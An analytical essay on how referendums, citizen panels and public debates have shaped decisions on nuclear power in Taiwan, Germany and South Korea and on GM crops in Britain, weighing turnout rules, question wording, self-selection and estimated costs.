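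According to the Taipei Times (2018), the 2018 vote was the only one of that day's ten referendums that bound the government directly, because it repealed an article of law. That article set the phase-out deadline, but the phase-out continued after its repeal because no reactor's 40-year licence was extended. The dates for requesting an extension had already passed at two of the three plants. At the third, Maanshan, the request was due the following year, and officials said they needed four or five years to assess an extension. In January 2019, two months after 59% of voters had backed repeal, the economy minister ruled out extensions and restarts, citing "strong public objection".

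The result also varied with exposure to the risk. Yes votes outnumbered no votes in the districts with operating plants. On Orchid Island, which stores nearly 100,000 barrels of low-level radioactive waste, residents voted no by 817 to 634.

The pro-nuclear side lost Taiwan's 2021 referendum. Focus Taiwan's *REFERENDUMS 2021/4th Nuclear Power Plant referendum defeated* (2021) noted that the proposal would have failed even if the totals had been reversed, because neither side reached a quarter of the electorate.

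Taiwan voted in August 2025 on restarting the Maanshan nuclear plant, three months after its last reactor closed. About 74% of those who chose yes or no wanted a restart, but turnout was 29.53% and the yes side fell about 660,000 votes short of passing. Anti-nuclear campaigners read the abstention of over 70% of voters as a lack of appetite for the plant, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan’s vote to switch on nuclear power falls short*. Huang Kuo-chang, whose party had proposed the vote, stressed that yes votes outnumbered no votes by nearly three to one. Neither side could know what the 14 million people who did not vote thought. President Lai Ching-te told reporters that nuclear safety was a scientific issue "that cannot be resolved through a single vote" (Taipei Times, 2025), but he asked the regulator to write rules for a safety review.

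This failed referendum had more practical effect than the successful one in 2018. The legislature had already changed the law to let reactors run for 60 years, and the state utility applied in March 2026 to restart Maanshan. By late September the regulator had completed its review of the plan, though safety inspections remained, and the economy minister had said the plant could reopen as soon as 2028 (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan*, 2026). The two opposition parties' majority in the legislature and the growing demand for electricity from chip factories and AI each probably mattered more than the vote.

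On 28 November 2026 Taiwan's voters passed the proposal to abandon the nuclear-free policy by 7.4 million votes to 4.6 million, or 62% of valid votes. The result neither repeals the existing legal provisions nor authorises a restart, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The authorities must take the steps needed to carry it out, and the executive may not alter the policy for two years, according to 陳 (2026), in *743萬票同意 廢除非核家園公投通過*. The cabinet said it respected the vote but repeated its three conditions for nuclear power, which are assured safety, a solution for the waste and social consensus. It did not say what would count as consensus.

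### Wording, timing and thresholds

The drafters of each question influenced how people could use their vote. In Sweden they left out the option of keeping nuclear power. In Taiwan the 2025 proposal made a restart conditional on official confirmation of safety, so voters who doubted the officials had to vote against restarting a plant described as safe. The 2026 question mentioned a benefit, asking about using nuclear power "to revitalise the economy". A poll with that wording could be criticised for leading its respondents.

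Votes soon after an accident are harder to interpret. Fukushima was evidence that a rich country with experienced engineers could lose control of a plant, and voters were entitled to use it. But an accident also makes the danger of nuclear power vivid while the harm from burning coal goes unnoticed. Both Italian votes came within 20 months of a disaster, so we cannot tell from them what Italians would have decided in a quieter year. Austria's vote preceded Three Mile Island, so opposition could win without a recent accident.

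Turnout thresholds are meant to stop a small minority from deciding for everyone, but their design affects how people campaign. In Italy, a referendum is valid only if half the electorate takes part. If 48% of eligible voters vote for repeal and 5% vote against it, turnout is 53% and the repeal passes. If the 5% stay at home, turnout drops to 48% and the repeal fails, so opponents can do better by abstaining than by voting no. Taiwan avoids this incentive by requiring yes votes from a quarter of the electorate, so a no vote can never help a proposal pass. But a proposal backed by 24% of the electorate fails even if nobody votes against it, and opponents who expect a low turnout gain little by arguing their case.

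The choice of polling day can then decide the result. After the crowded ballot of 2018, Taiwan's legislature moved referendums to a separate day, the fourth Saturday of August in every second year, under the Central Election Commission's *Referendum Act* (2019). In 2021 voters rejected a proposal to hold them alongside elections again. Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) reports that a 2025 amendment again allowed both on the same day. Turnout for the nuclear referendum rose from 29.53% to 62.79% in 2026, and the yes side won even though its share of the vote fell from 74% to 62%.

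Turnout was higher, but the political scientist Wei-hao Huang told the Associated Press that the issue barely appeared in the campaign and that the KMT had wanted it on the ballot to bring out its own voters (ABC News, *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy*, 2026).

It is also hard to decide how long a referendum result should bind a government. Taiwan's results bind for two years, but a new reactor can take a decade to build. A permanently binding vote, however, would let people who died long ago decide for those who now pay the electricity bills. Sweden's and Italy's parliaments changed course after general elections and open debate, which is easier to defend than what Taiwan's government did within weeks of the 2018 result. Closing a reactor is much harder to undo than keeping it running, so a government that dislikes a pro-nuclear vote can defeat it by waiting until licences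 lapse and staff leave.

### Germany, 2011 to 2023

Germany's phase-out began before Fukushima. In 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that capped how much more electricity each reactor could produce, which would have closed the last of them in the early 2020s. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' operating lives by an average of 12 years. Three days after the Fukushima accident it suspended the extension, and seven of the oldest reactors went offline, joining an eighth that was already idle.

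The Reactor Safety Commission, made up of engineers and scientists, found that German plants had larger safety margins than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. An ethics commission, whose members included scientists, church leaders and politicians, recommended that Germany give up nuclear power within a decade. It accepted that the German reactors had not become more dangerous, but argued that confidence in experts' ability to foresee the worst case had fallen. On 30 June 2011 the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to keep the eight reactors shut and close the other nine by the end of 2022.

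Germany held no referendum on the phase-out, and federal law offers no ordinary route to one on such a question, but public opinion still mattered a great deal. Polls in spring 2011 found large majorities for leaving nuclear power, and two weeks after the Fukushima accident the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg to lead a state government for the first time. Opinion later turned against the phase-out. After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, parliament let the last three reactors run until 15 April 2023. In an ARD poll that month, 59% of respondents called the closure wrong and 34% called it right.

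### What the phase-out cost

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha produced the best-known estimate of the phase-out's costs in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They used hourly records of power plant operations and a machine-learning model that related each plant's output to market conditions such as demand. The model predicted how the other plants would have run between 2011 and 2017 if the closed reactors had kept going. Comparing this prediction with what happened, they found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear output.

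Their 2019 working paper estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of this came from some 1,100 additional deaths a year, which they attributed to air pollution from fossil fuels. The 2022 journal version lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

Those totals depend heavily on the value placed on a life. Seventy per cent of the $12 billion comes from 1,100 deaths, valued at about $7.6 million each, and a lower value would shrink the cost without changing how many people died. Critics also object that the model adds the reactors back but leaves wind and solar power as they were. If the phase-out encouraged some of that investment, then keeping the reactors would have meant fewer turbines and more coal power than the model assumes, and the estimate is too high. This is a fair point, though generous support for renewables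 dated from 2000, and Germany could have kept both that support and the reactors. Defenders of the policy add that coal generation roughly halved between 2010 and 2023, but it could have fallen faster with the reactors running.

The remaining dispute is about the accidents that Germany avoided. Fukushima has cost Japanese taxpayers about $188 billion. Ignoring the difference between dollars and euros, avoiding disasters of that size would offset the phase-out's lowest estimated cost, €3 billion a year, only if the closed reactors would otherwise have had one about every 60 years. The world has had two accidents with very large releases, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, eight reactors would have one about every 1,250 years. The record is thin, and an accident in crowded western Germany might cost several times more than Fukushima, but the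 rate is about twenty times too low to offset the phase-out's cost. On money and expected deaths alone, closing reactors before coal plants was very probably a mistake. Someone can still prefer it by giving special weight to avoiding a catastrophe that makes a region uninhabitable, but that is a value judgement that led to people's deaths.

### Roeser's two pitfalls

In The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Sabine Roeser describes two mistakes in responding to public fear. In the "technocratic pitfall", officials dismiss people's emotions and rely on formal risk analysis. In the "populist pitfall", they treat those emotions as decisive and give way without discussing them. Roeser considers Germany's 2011 phase-out decision an example of the populist pitfall, because the government decided immediately and without public debate.

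Roeser thinks both mistakes come from assuming that emotion is the opposite of reason. People with damage to a brain area involved in emotion can keep their measured intelligence but lose the ability to make sensible decisions about risk. Emotions can also draw attention to moral facts that a probability leaves out. Indignation may alert people to a risk imposed without consent, and sympathy to an unfair division of harm and benefit. Roeser therefore wants public deliberation in which people state their fears, examine them and sometimes change them. Engineers would discuss what a meltdown would do as well as how unlikely it is.

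Roeser's account of Germany is too simple. The first closures were abrupt, but Germans had argued about nuclear power since the 1970s, two governments had passed opposing laws on it, and the ethics commission held a long televised hearing. A better criticism is that the commission had about eight weeks and reported to a government that had already shown which answer it wanted. The commission also gave too little attention to what would replace the reactors in the meantime, and the deaths came from those replacements.

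Roeser expects people who feel heard to make concessions, perhaps enough to reach a consensus, but does not explain who decides if they do not. Roeser also suggests that debate should focus more on the conditions under which nuclear power is acceptable than on whether it is acceptable. This would look to an Austrian who voted no as if the decision had already been made. South Korea tested a form of organised deliberation in 2017, when a citizens' panel studied two half-built reactors.

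### Did appeals to science prolong the stalemate?

In "Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate" (*The New Atlantis*, 2020), Taylor Dotson, who studies the politics of technology, and Michael Bouchey blame the long American deadlock over nuclear power on advocates who claimed that science had settled the question. They argue that this habit, which they call "political scientism", leads each side to regard the other as ignorant, so nobody negotiates.

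Dotson and Bouchey first argue that the facts cannot settle the debate in the way advocates hope. Estimates of deaths from Chernobyl range from at most 200 to 985,000. The low figure includes only deaths that researchers can attribute directly, while an estimate of 27,000 adds the deaths expected from a tiny increase in cancer risk across a huge population. Choosing between them involves a judgment about how to treat uncertain harm. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg called such questions "trans-scientific" because people can ask them in the language of science but science cannot answer them. This is a good reason to distrust any single estimate, but the estimates are not all equally good. Dotson and Bouchey describe the highest as extreme because it counts every death among the clean-up crews as a result of the accident.

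Dotson and Bouchey also argue that the United States might have found a reactor design people trusted if it had chosen more slowly and with more dissent. American officials chose the light-water reactor, which needs constant cooling even after it shuts down, largely because the navy wanted a compact submarine design quickly. Admiral Hyman Rickover controlled both the naval programme and the government's reactor development. Manufacturers then sold large versions at a loss to win the market, before anyone had much experience with the alternatives. Dotson and Bouchey propose developing several small designs in stages, with citizens taking part and the option of abandoning nuclear power left open.

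Supporters of lay influence find their best evidence that lay people can improve a reactor at Comanche Peak in Texas. Juanita Ellis, a church secretary, led a citizens' group that challenged the plant's licence in the 1980s with information from engineers who had worked there. Inspectors found more than 5,000 defective pipe supports. Experts inside the company had known of the faults and had reason to keep quiet. The company gave the group access to the site and a seat on its safety board, and Ellis dropped her opposition.

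The same case also supports the main objection, that public participation can cause delay and raise costs. Ellis's campaign delayed the plant by six years, and its price rose from $780 million to $11 billion, though the defects themselves must explain part of that. Dotson and Bouchey reply that earlier participation might have avoided the delay, which is plausible but unproven. France is also a difficult case for their argument, because excluding the public did not end in stalemate there. The French government launched a huge programme of light-water reactors in 1974 with almost no parliamentary debate, and within about 15 years nuclear power supplied most of the country's electricity.

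Delay also harms people who take no part in the debate. Brennan (2026) argues in *Nuclear Power* that critics compare the possible harms of reactors with an imagined harmless alternative, although carbon emissions and insecure energy supplies are also imposed risks. The German estimates quantify one harm of the alternatives. Participation that takes years may be worth the delay when it uncovers 5,000 bad pipe supports, but the deaths caused in the meantime by other sources of electricity should also be counted.

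### Public support in 2025 and 2026

Opinion has moved towards nuclear power in several countries. Gallup found in March 2025 that 61% of Americans favoured it, one point below the record set in 2010. Pew found that year that 59% wanted more nuclear plants, up from 43% in 2020. In Pew's 2015 surveys, 65% of scientists and 45% of the public favoured building more, so public support is now close to the level among scientists a decade earlier. In Germany, a spring 2025 survey by the polling firm Innofact found 55% for a return to nuclear power and 36% against.

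Pollsters did not specify a site in those questions, and support for more reactors may not extend to a reactor nearby. Better public understanding of radiation is only one possible cause of the change. Others include higher energy prices, the war in Ukraine, worry about the climate and the time since Fukushima. Another accident could reverse the trend, as Fukushima reversed a recovery in support in several countries.

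By late 2026 the shift had led to legislation in Italy and a public vote in Taiwan, but both governments still had to find somewhere to put the nuclear waste. Italy has planned a national repository for years, but none of the places officials judged suitable has agreed to host it.

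## South Korea's citizen panel on two unfinished reactors

Moon Jae-in won South Korea's presidential election in May 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power. He had pledged to build no new reactors, close old ones at the end of their design lives, and scrap Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two large reactors under construction on the coast near Busan. The two were 28.8% complete and had cost about $1.4 billion. The election was poor evidence of what voters wanted done with the two reactors because, as Kim and Bae (2021) point out in *공론화 결론의 수용요인 비교분석*, four of the five main candidates had supported a phase-out.

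Many people worried about earthquakes after a strong one struck nearby Gyeongju in September 2016. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017), an environmental group said the reactors could withstand a magnitude 6.9 earthquake, but the country might experience one of 7.5. Residents, however, expected jobs and payments from the project, and the union at its developer, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), protested against stopping it. On 27 June the cabinet decided to suspend construction and hold a public deliberation on the two reactors, but kept the rest of the phase-out as policy. KHNP expected the three-month pause to cost about $88 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

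### How the panel worked

A committee of nine, with members from fields such as statistics and conflict management, ran the process. It used a deliberative poll, a form of citizen panel that the American political scientist James Fishkin introduced in 1988. Researchers question a random sample, give its members information and time to discuss it, and then question them again. In South Korea this took seven weeks:

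1. From 25 August to 9 September, pollsters questioned 20,006 people, whom they had sampled by region, sex and age. Kim and Bae report that 5,047 were willing to join a panel. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, gives 5,981.
2. The committee drew 500 of the volunteers at random, in proportion to sex, age and opinion on the reactors (for, against or undecided).
3. On 16 September, 478 of them attended an orientation day. A second questionnaire tested their knowledge and asked what they valued, but did not ask which side they favoured.
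4. For the next four weeks they studied at home, with a 70-page sourcebook, 11 video lectures and experts from both sides who answered questions.
5. From 13 to 15 October, 471 members met in the city of Cheonan and filled in a third questionnaire on arrival. In each of four sessions both sides gave presentations, groups of nine or ten talked for an hour, and each group put one question to each side.
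6. The fourth questionnaire, at the end, required everyone to choose between stopping and resuming.

The committee had announced beforehand that it would recommend the majority's choice if the gap between the two sides was larger than the sampling error.

### The dispute over the study materials

The committee wrote the first two chapters of the sourcebook, on the procedure and on nuclear power in Korea. Industry bodies wrote a chapter arguing for resuming construction, and a coalition of environmental groups wrote one arguing for stopping it. The committee reversed the order of these two opposing chapters in half the copies. Nuclear experts checked the numbers in them, but nobody reviewed the other claims.

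The day before the orientation, the coalition threatened to withdraw, accusing the committee of going back on the rules for the sourcebook. In *신고리 5,6호기 건설재개 측 대표단 입장* (2017), the Korean Nuclear Society (한국원자력학회) denied that the rules had changed. Five days later, at the coalition's request, the committee asked the government to stop KHNP and state research institutes from campaigning. The delegation for resuming construction (신고리 5,6호기 공론화위원회 건설재개 측 대표단, 2017) called this one-sided because the government was still promoting its phase-out.

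When the sourcebook appeared, the Korean Nuclear Society complained that it had challenged 19 statements in its opponents' chapter, and that the opponents had corrected two and let it add footnotes to five, leaving 12 unchanged. In October the society objected to a video that attributed 1,368 deaths to the Fukushima accident, a figure it said Japan's government had formally denied. Both complaints come from one side of the dispute, but they show a real weakness, because panel members had to judge some contradictory claims without a neutral referee. The society's side won the vote despite any errors that remained in its opponents' material.

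### What the members decided

The committee's chair, Kim Ji-hyung, announced on 20 October that 59.5% of the panel's members had chosen to resume construction and 40.5% to stop it (김, 2017, *신고리 5·6호기 공론화위원회 위원장 발표문*). The stated margin of error was 3.6 points, smaller than the 4.5 given by the simple formula for a random sample of 471 because the committee took account of the panel's balance by sex and age. The two shares must add up to 100%, so the margin of error for the gap between them is about 7 points, well below the actual gap of 19.

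*신고리 원전 공론조사 데이터 분석을 통한 기술 시민권 탐색* (김, 김 and colleagues, 2018) used the released data to follow each panel member from the first survey to the last. Its table uses a version of the final question that still let people remain undecided.

| First answer | Members | Ended for stopping | Ended for resuming | Ended undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 137 | 108 | 23 | 6 |
| Resume | 173 | 10 | 161 | 2 |
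| Withheld judgement | 132 | 64 | 63 | 5 |
| Don't know | 29 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| All | 471 | 191 | 265 | 15 |

At the start, 36.7% of the panel's members wanted to resume construction, 29.1% wanted to stop it and 34.2% were undecided. By the time they arrived in Cheonan for the weekend, the figures were roughly 44%, 33% and 23%, judging from the study's breakdown by education. After the weekend, 56.3% wanted to resume, 40.6% wanted to stop and 3.2% were undecided.

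The final questionnaire also asked about the long-term future of nuclear power. Among respondents, 53.2% wanted to reduce it, 35.5% to maintain it and 9.7% to expand it. The committee had not planned this question. The government treated its phase-out policy as settled, but the nuclear industry used the debate to attack the policy, and the committee decided it could not avoid the subject.

The two majorities are consistent because the questions concerned different reactors. A country can finish two reactors it has already begun, plan no more, and let the old ones close. Sweden's voters had endorsed much the same policy in 1980. Isozaki (2018), in *韓国におけるエネルギー政策転換と「民意」*, infers that members put safety first and wanted less nuclear power, but judged that other sources could not replace it quickly. On a seven-point scale of importance, they gave safety an average of 6.7 and a stable electricity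 supply 6.33. However, the two majorities may have overlapped little, since shares of 59.5% and 53.2% guarantee only that about 13% of members chose both.

### How the government responded

The panel's advice was not legally binding, but the government adopted it within days. On 24 October the cabinet resumed construction and approved a plan that cancelled six future reactors, according to *신고리 5·6호기 건설 재개 방침과 에너지전환(탈원전) 로드맵 확정* (2017). The plan also ruled out life extensions for old reactors and set a target of 20% renewable electricity by 2030, up from 7%. The number of reactors in South Korea would rise from 24 to 28 in 2022, then fall to 14 in 2038.

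The losing side had several reasons to let the decision stand. The rule for reading the result was public before the vote, and opponents of construction had written part of the material. They also gained more than they lost, since the six cancelled reactors would have had a capacity of 8.8 gigawatts and the two that went ahead have 2.8. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reports that Moon, who had also lost, asked supporters of the original pledge to accept the outcome. The committee had asked members what the winners should do for the losers. A third chose stricter safety standards, and 74 people wrote in that the industry needed to end corruption and be more open. Asia Business Daily reports that KHNP has since run a monitoring group of local residents who inspect the building work.

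Some people who accepted the decision still thought it unfair. 김 and colleagues quote an environmental activist who called the process deliberative democracy in name only. Activists had said from the start that it was a "tilted playing field", because one view already dominated when the panel began.

### Did information change people's minds?

Support for resuming construction rose from 36.7% to 59.5%, mostly because undecided people chose a side, so the rise overstates how much learning the facts changed people's minds. Among members who had an opinion, 56% favoured resuming before any study and 58% did afterwards. The undecided split 81 to 73 for resuming, which added little to its lead. Most of the increase in the lead came from the few people who switched sides, 23 to resuming and 10 to stopping.

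Fourteen of those 23 were in their twenties or thirties. Half of them said they had worried about the stability of the electricity supply, and two cited the 2.8 trillion won that cancelling would cost. That figure included money already spent, which the country could not recover by finishing the reactors. But the spending was still a legitimate consideration, because completing a partly built reactor costs less than building a new one.

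Members did learn, with their average score on an eight-question quiz rising from 2.8 to 6.0. But 김 and colleagues warn that some members may have remembered the answers, because the committee used the same questions each time. The questions also covered facts such as which fuel Korean reactors use and how many were running, so a person could answer all eight correctly without better understanding how likely an accident was.

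*Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes* examined which parts of the process were associated with participants changing their choice. It found the strongest association for small-group discussion. Televised debates were associated with shifts towards stopping construction, and debates between experts with shifts towards resuming it. These are associations, and people who have just changed sides may credit whichever session they remember best. None of the four surveys followed up with people outside the panel, so the committee could not compare panel members with similar people who had not studied the issue over the same weeks.

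The setting may have influenced members too. One member wrote in the newspaper Hankyoreh (*나는 신고리 5·6호기 공론조사 시민참여단입니다*, 2017) about arriving at the orientation straight from a night shift. The member saw people demonstrating for construction through the bus window and briefly feared reprisals if the panel voted to stop. Others complained that an hour was too short for a group of nine or ten, especially as they spent part of it drafting questions.

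Japan's experience suggests that studying nuclear power does not always lead people to favour it. Matsui (2020) compares the Korean panel with a deliberative poll that the Japanese government held in 2012, the year after Fukushima, in which support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly.

### Can a panel speak for people who did not take part?

Ulsan residents outside the panel had no vote on the reactors in their city, had not authorised the panel's 471 members to decide, and could not remove them. Only six members lived in Ulsan, because a national sample gives neighbours no extra weight. A local panel can also leave neighbours out. In 2020 a panel on storing spent fuel at the Wolseong plant drew all its 145 members from the city of Gyeongju, according to Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee*, so it excluded people in neighbouring Ulsan. The Shin-Kori panel's members were also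 volunteers, and at least two-thirds of the people in the first survey had not offered to join. The committee could balance the panel by age, sex and opinion, but not by willingness to take part.

The use of volunteers probably does not explain the panel's majority for resuming construction. About 68% of members had been to college, probably a larger share than among adults generally, and these members were less supportive of resuming than the rest. People who had answered "don't know" also made up a smaller share of the panel than of the first survey, and those who took part favoured resuming by two to one. A more typical panel might therefore have backed construction more strongly.

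In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?*, Fishkin answers the wider objection by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Open meetings attract lobbyists and people with strong feelings, while specialists who decide alone will probably apply their own values. A random sample at least shows what the country might think if everyone had the chance to study the question. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it does not show that anyone outside the panel consented. Consent has to come through the elected government, which could have rejected the advice and would have had to defend doing so. The committee held public debates around the country and broadcasters showed experts arguing so that others could follow, but people who watched none of this still had the opinions they started with.

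### A narrow question

The government chose the question, and both sides suspected it of doing so to its own advantage. Some commentators thought that suspending construction first put pressure on members to vote against it. From the other side, a supporter of the phase-out objected in The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* that a panel on two reactors already under construction had missed the larger issue of energy policy. The future of energy policy was only one of the five topics in each side's video lectures, yet the government then cited the 53.2% in support of cancelling six reactors.

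The narrow question also made the panel's advice easy for the government to follow. Kim and Bae compare it with a panel in the island province of Jeju, which advised against letting the country's first for-profit hospital open. The governor promised to respect the advice, then gave the hospital a conditional licence. Kim and Bae say the outcomes differed partly because resuming construction fitted a plan already under way, whereas refusing the hospital would have wasted a large investment and contradicted the province's own policy. They also judge that the Jeju panel deliberated less well, so the two cases cannot show which factor mattered most.

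The panel's long-term advice did not last. In a government survey in January 2026, 70% of respondents wanted the new reactors in the current electricity plan to go ahead (Asia Business Daily, *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey*). In June, KHNP chose a site for two of them (World Nuclear News, *Sites selected for Korean nuclear new build*, 2026). In October, the regulator approved ten more years of operation for two old reactors that the 2017 plan would have closed (World Nuclear News, *Korea's Kori 3 and 4 set for restarts in 2027*, 2026).

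That month the government also set up a committee to run a citizen panel on building reactors, whose findings it would consult when drafting the next electricity plan, according to the daily Seoul Shinmun (서울신문) in *‘원전 건설’ 시민 인식 변화 듣는다...제12차 전기본 공론화위 출범* (2026). By 3 December the process had stalled over whether the panel should discuss the years to 2040 or to 2050, the magazine Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21) reported in *원전 공론화 파행… 바늘 허리에 실 매려다, 꼬여버린 시간표* (2026). The date matters because two recent Korean reactors took about 17 years from the basic plan to completion, so a reactor approved now might contribute nothing by 2040 but a great deal by 2050.

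## Genetically modified crops: Britain's public debate and Europe's restrictions

In 2003 the British government asked the public about GM crops before deciding whether farmers could grow them commercially. It held open meetings and gave out questionnaires that anyone could fill in, whereas South Korea's 2017 panel drew its members by lot and had them study for weeks.

The government had reason to be careful. In 1996, after years of official assurances that British beef was safe, ministers admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people. Soon afterwards unlabelled GM soya arrived from North America, scientists argued in public over the safety of GM potatoes, and campaigners began destroying trial crops.

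### The GM Nation? debate

An advisory commission on agricultural biotechnology proposed a public debate on GM crops in 2001. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), written by the debate's official evaluators, reports that Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, accepted the idea in July 2002 and committed the government to "listening to what people say". *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) describes this as a pledge to take lay views into account alongside expert advice. The result was therefore advisory from the start. A science review and a study of costs and benefits ran in parallel, and a minister told parliament that policy would rest on "all the available information" (Hansard, 2003).

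The organisers let lay people influence the questions. In November 2002 they held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, eight of them with members of the public who had not been active on the issue, and used what they heard to write the questionnaire. The main debate lasted from 3 June to 18 July 2003 and had three parts:

- Open meetings. Six national events drew about 1,000 people. Councils and other large organisations hosted about 40 more, and local groups held over 600. Some 20,000 people took part in all.
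- A questionnaire with 13 attitude statements and two open questions, on paper and online. People returned 36,557 copies.
- Ten closed discussion groups, with 77 members recruited to reflect the make-up of the population. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and members read about GM and kept diaries in between.

The results came out on 24 September. GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003) reproduces the official analysis of the questionnaires. About 54% of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in the United Kingdom, 18% would accept them only if there was no risk of cross-contamination, and 2% would accept them in any circumstances. When asked about GM food, 8% were happy to eat it and 86% were not. The BBC and Just Food, a trade news site, put the share who were happy to eat it at 2%, apparently confusing two questions.

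The "never" answers were also a little less firm than the headlines suggested. They came from an open question, and 49% of respondents named some condition under which GM crops would be acceptable. Since 54% said "never", at least 3% must have given both answers.

The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* reports that the closed groups also opposed early commercial growing, but were less certain of their views and preferred delay to rejection. After two weeks they were more convinced that GM could bring medical benefits and more worried about its risks. The organisers first used these groups to argue that the wider public was not completely different from the people at the meetings. They played the claim down after Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed it in a letter to Nature. The groups' growing worry about risks counts against the idea that opposition disappears once people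 are informed. But the 77 members largely chose their own reading, including newspapers, and there was no comparison group of similar people who had read nothing.

### How self-selection produced the gap

The evaluators commissioned their own survey to check whether the questionnaire responses reflected public opinion. The polling firm MORI interviewed 1,363 people in their homes between 19 July and 12 September 2003. According to Ipsos' *GM Food*, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. The survey reused the debate's attitude statements, so its results can be compared more closely with the questionnaire responses.

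| Share who agreed | Debate questionnaires | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| Too little is known about long-term effects on health | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| GM crops could benefit consumers (the debate questionnaire asked about cheaper food) | 14% | 45% |
| GM crops could benefit the environment (the debate questionnaire asked about using fewer chemicals) | 14% | 44% |

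People who returned a questionnaire and people interviewed at home both thought that too little was known. Most of those who returned a questionnaire ruled out benefits, but many of those interviewed at home did not. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, concluded that British opinion was fragmented, with much ambivalence as well as outright opposition.

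Self-selection can produce a gap like this without any organised campaign. Suppose 36% of a population opposes a technology, and opponents are r times as likely as everyone else to return a questionnaire. Their share of the replies is 0.36r / (0.36r + 0.64), which reaches 54% when r is 2.1. The two questions were different, so this is an illustration and not an estimate. Fewer than one adult in a thousand replied, so such a difference in response rates could easily have arisen. A random sample of 36,557 would have a margin of error of half a point, but collecting more self-selected replies only gives a more precise measure of the people who choose to reply.

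The organisers looked for signs of a campaign and found very few, since only three of the 200 replies they checked contained the same list of questions. They also noted that 22% of respondents had not visited the website, read the booklet or attended a meeting, and so had probably received the questionnaire from someone else. The organisers were reassured that these people's views were no different, but people tend to pass things on to friends who think as they do. South West England, with 8% of the population, supplied 22% of the replies.

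The survey's 36% may understate opposition. MORI had asked the same question in February and found 56% opposed, and in June, during the debate, it found 46%. A fall of 20 points in six months is large, and the final survey asked about GM food only after questions about other risks such as radioactive waste, which may have made it seem less alarming. Even so, the survey found nearly three opponents for every supporter. Pidgeon told FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* that it broadly matched the debate's findings on public concern, although outright opposition was probably lower. The debate was right about the direction of opinion but exaggerated its strength.

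### The farm-scale trials

People who took part in the debate wanted more research, and the results of a large experiment were due soon. English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, had warned in 1998 about crops engineered to survive weedkiller. Farmers who grow these crops can spray a broad-spectrum herbicide over the whole field, killing nearly every weed and sparing the crop. Fewer weeds mean fewer seeds and insects, and eventually fewer birds.

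The researchers sowed about 60 fields of each crop, beet, maize and spring oilseed rape. They planted half of every field with a conventional variety, which the farmer managed in the usual way, and the other half with a GM variety, which received the broad-spectrum herbicide. The two halves had the same soil, weather and farmer. Squire, one of the scientists, explains in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops* that the team calculated it would need 60 to 75 sites to detect an effect amid the ordinary variation in farming.

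The results, published on 16 October 2003, differed by crop. *Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* (Hawes, Haughton and colleagues, 2003) reports that in GM beet and rape, the weight of weeds and the number of seeds they shed were between a third and a sixth of those in the conventional halves. The number of weed seeds left in the soil was about 20% lower. In GM maize, by contrast, there was 82% more weed growth late in the season and 87% more seed. Much of this difference arose because farmers treated conventional maize with atrazine and related weedkillers, which killed almost everything. The European Union (EU) was phasing atrazine out.

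The spraying, not the genetic change, caused the damage in beet and rape. Chris Pollock, who chaired the trials' steering committee, pointed out that breeders can produce herbicide-tolerant crops without genetic modification (Walgate, *Mixed results in GM crop trial*). A rule that applies only to GM crops would therefore miss a conventional crop that did the same harm.

The trials addressed only part of the public's concerns. They studied wildlife, but the two most widely shared worries in the questionnaires were contamination of other crops and unknown long-term effects on health. The trials showed that GM crops, which the questionnaire had treated as a single thing, could help or harm wildlife depending on the crop and the chemicals used. But the results came three months after the last public meeting, too late to be used in the debate. Protesters also damaged some of the sites. Squire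 says the researchers lost little data, though some farmers suffered a good deal.

### The 2004 decision and the missing crop

In January 2004 the government's scientific advisers on releasing GM organisms concluded that growing the beet and rape as in the trials would harm weeds and probably the animals that depend on them, but that growing the maize that way would not (Times Higher Education's *UK government advisors identify adverse environmental effects in GM crop trial* (2004)). On 9 March Beckett told parliament that Britain would oppose the beet and the rape anywhere in the EU and accept the maize in principle. According to Hansard (2004), farmers would have to grow the maize as in the trials or in some other way that did no harm, and the developer would have to supply new evidence to renew its permit after October 2006.

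The Conservative spokesman, John Whittingdale, claimed the debate had shown that 90% of the public opposed commercial GM crops, and asked what its point had been. The results contain no such figure, and the survey the evaluators had published the month before found 36% opposed to GM food. Beckett replied that the commission that proposed the debate had never intended it as a referendum. This was true, but people who had been promised that the government would listen could reasonably have expected more than a mention in a speech. The evaluators judged that the debate had only a minor influence on policy.

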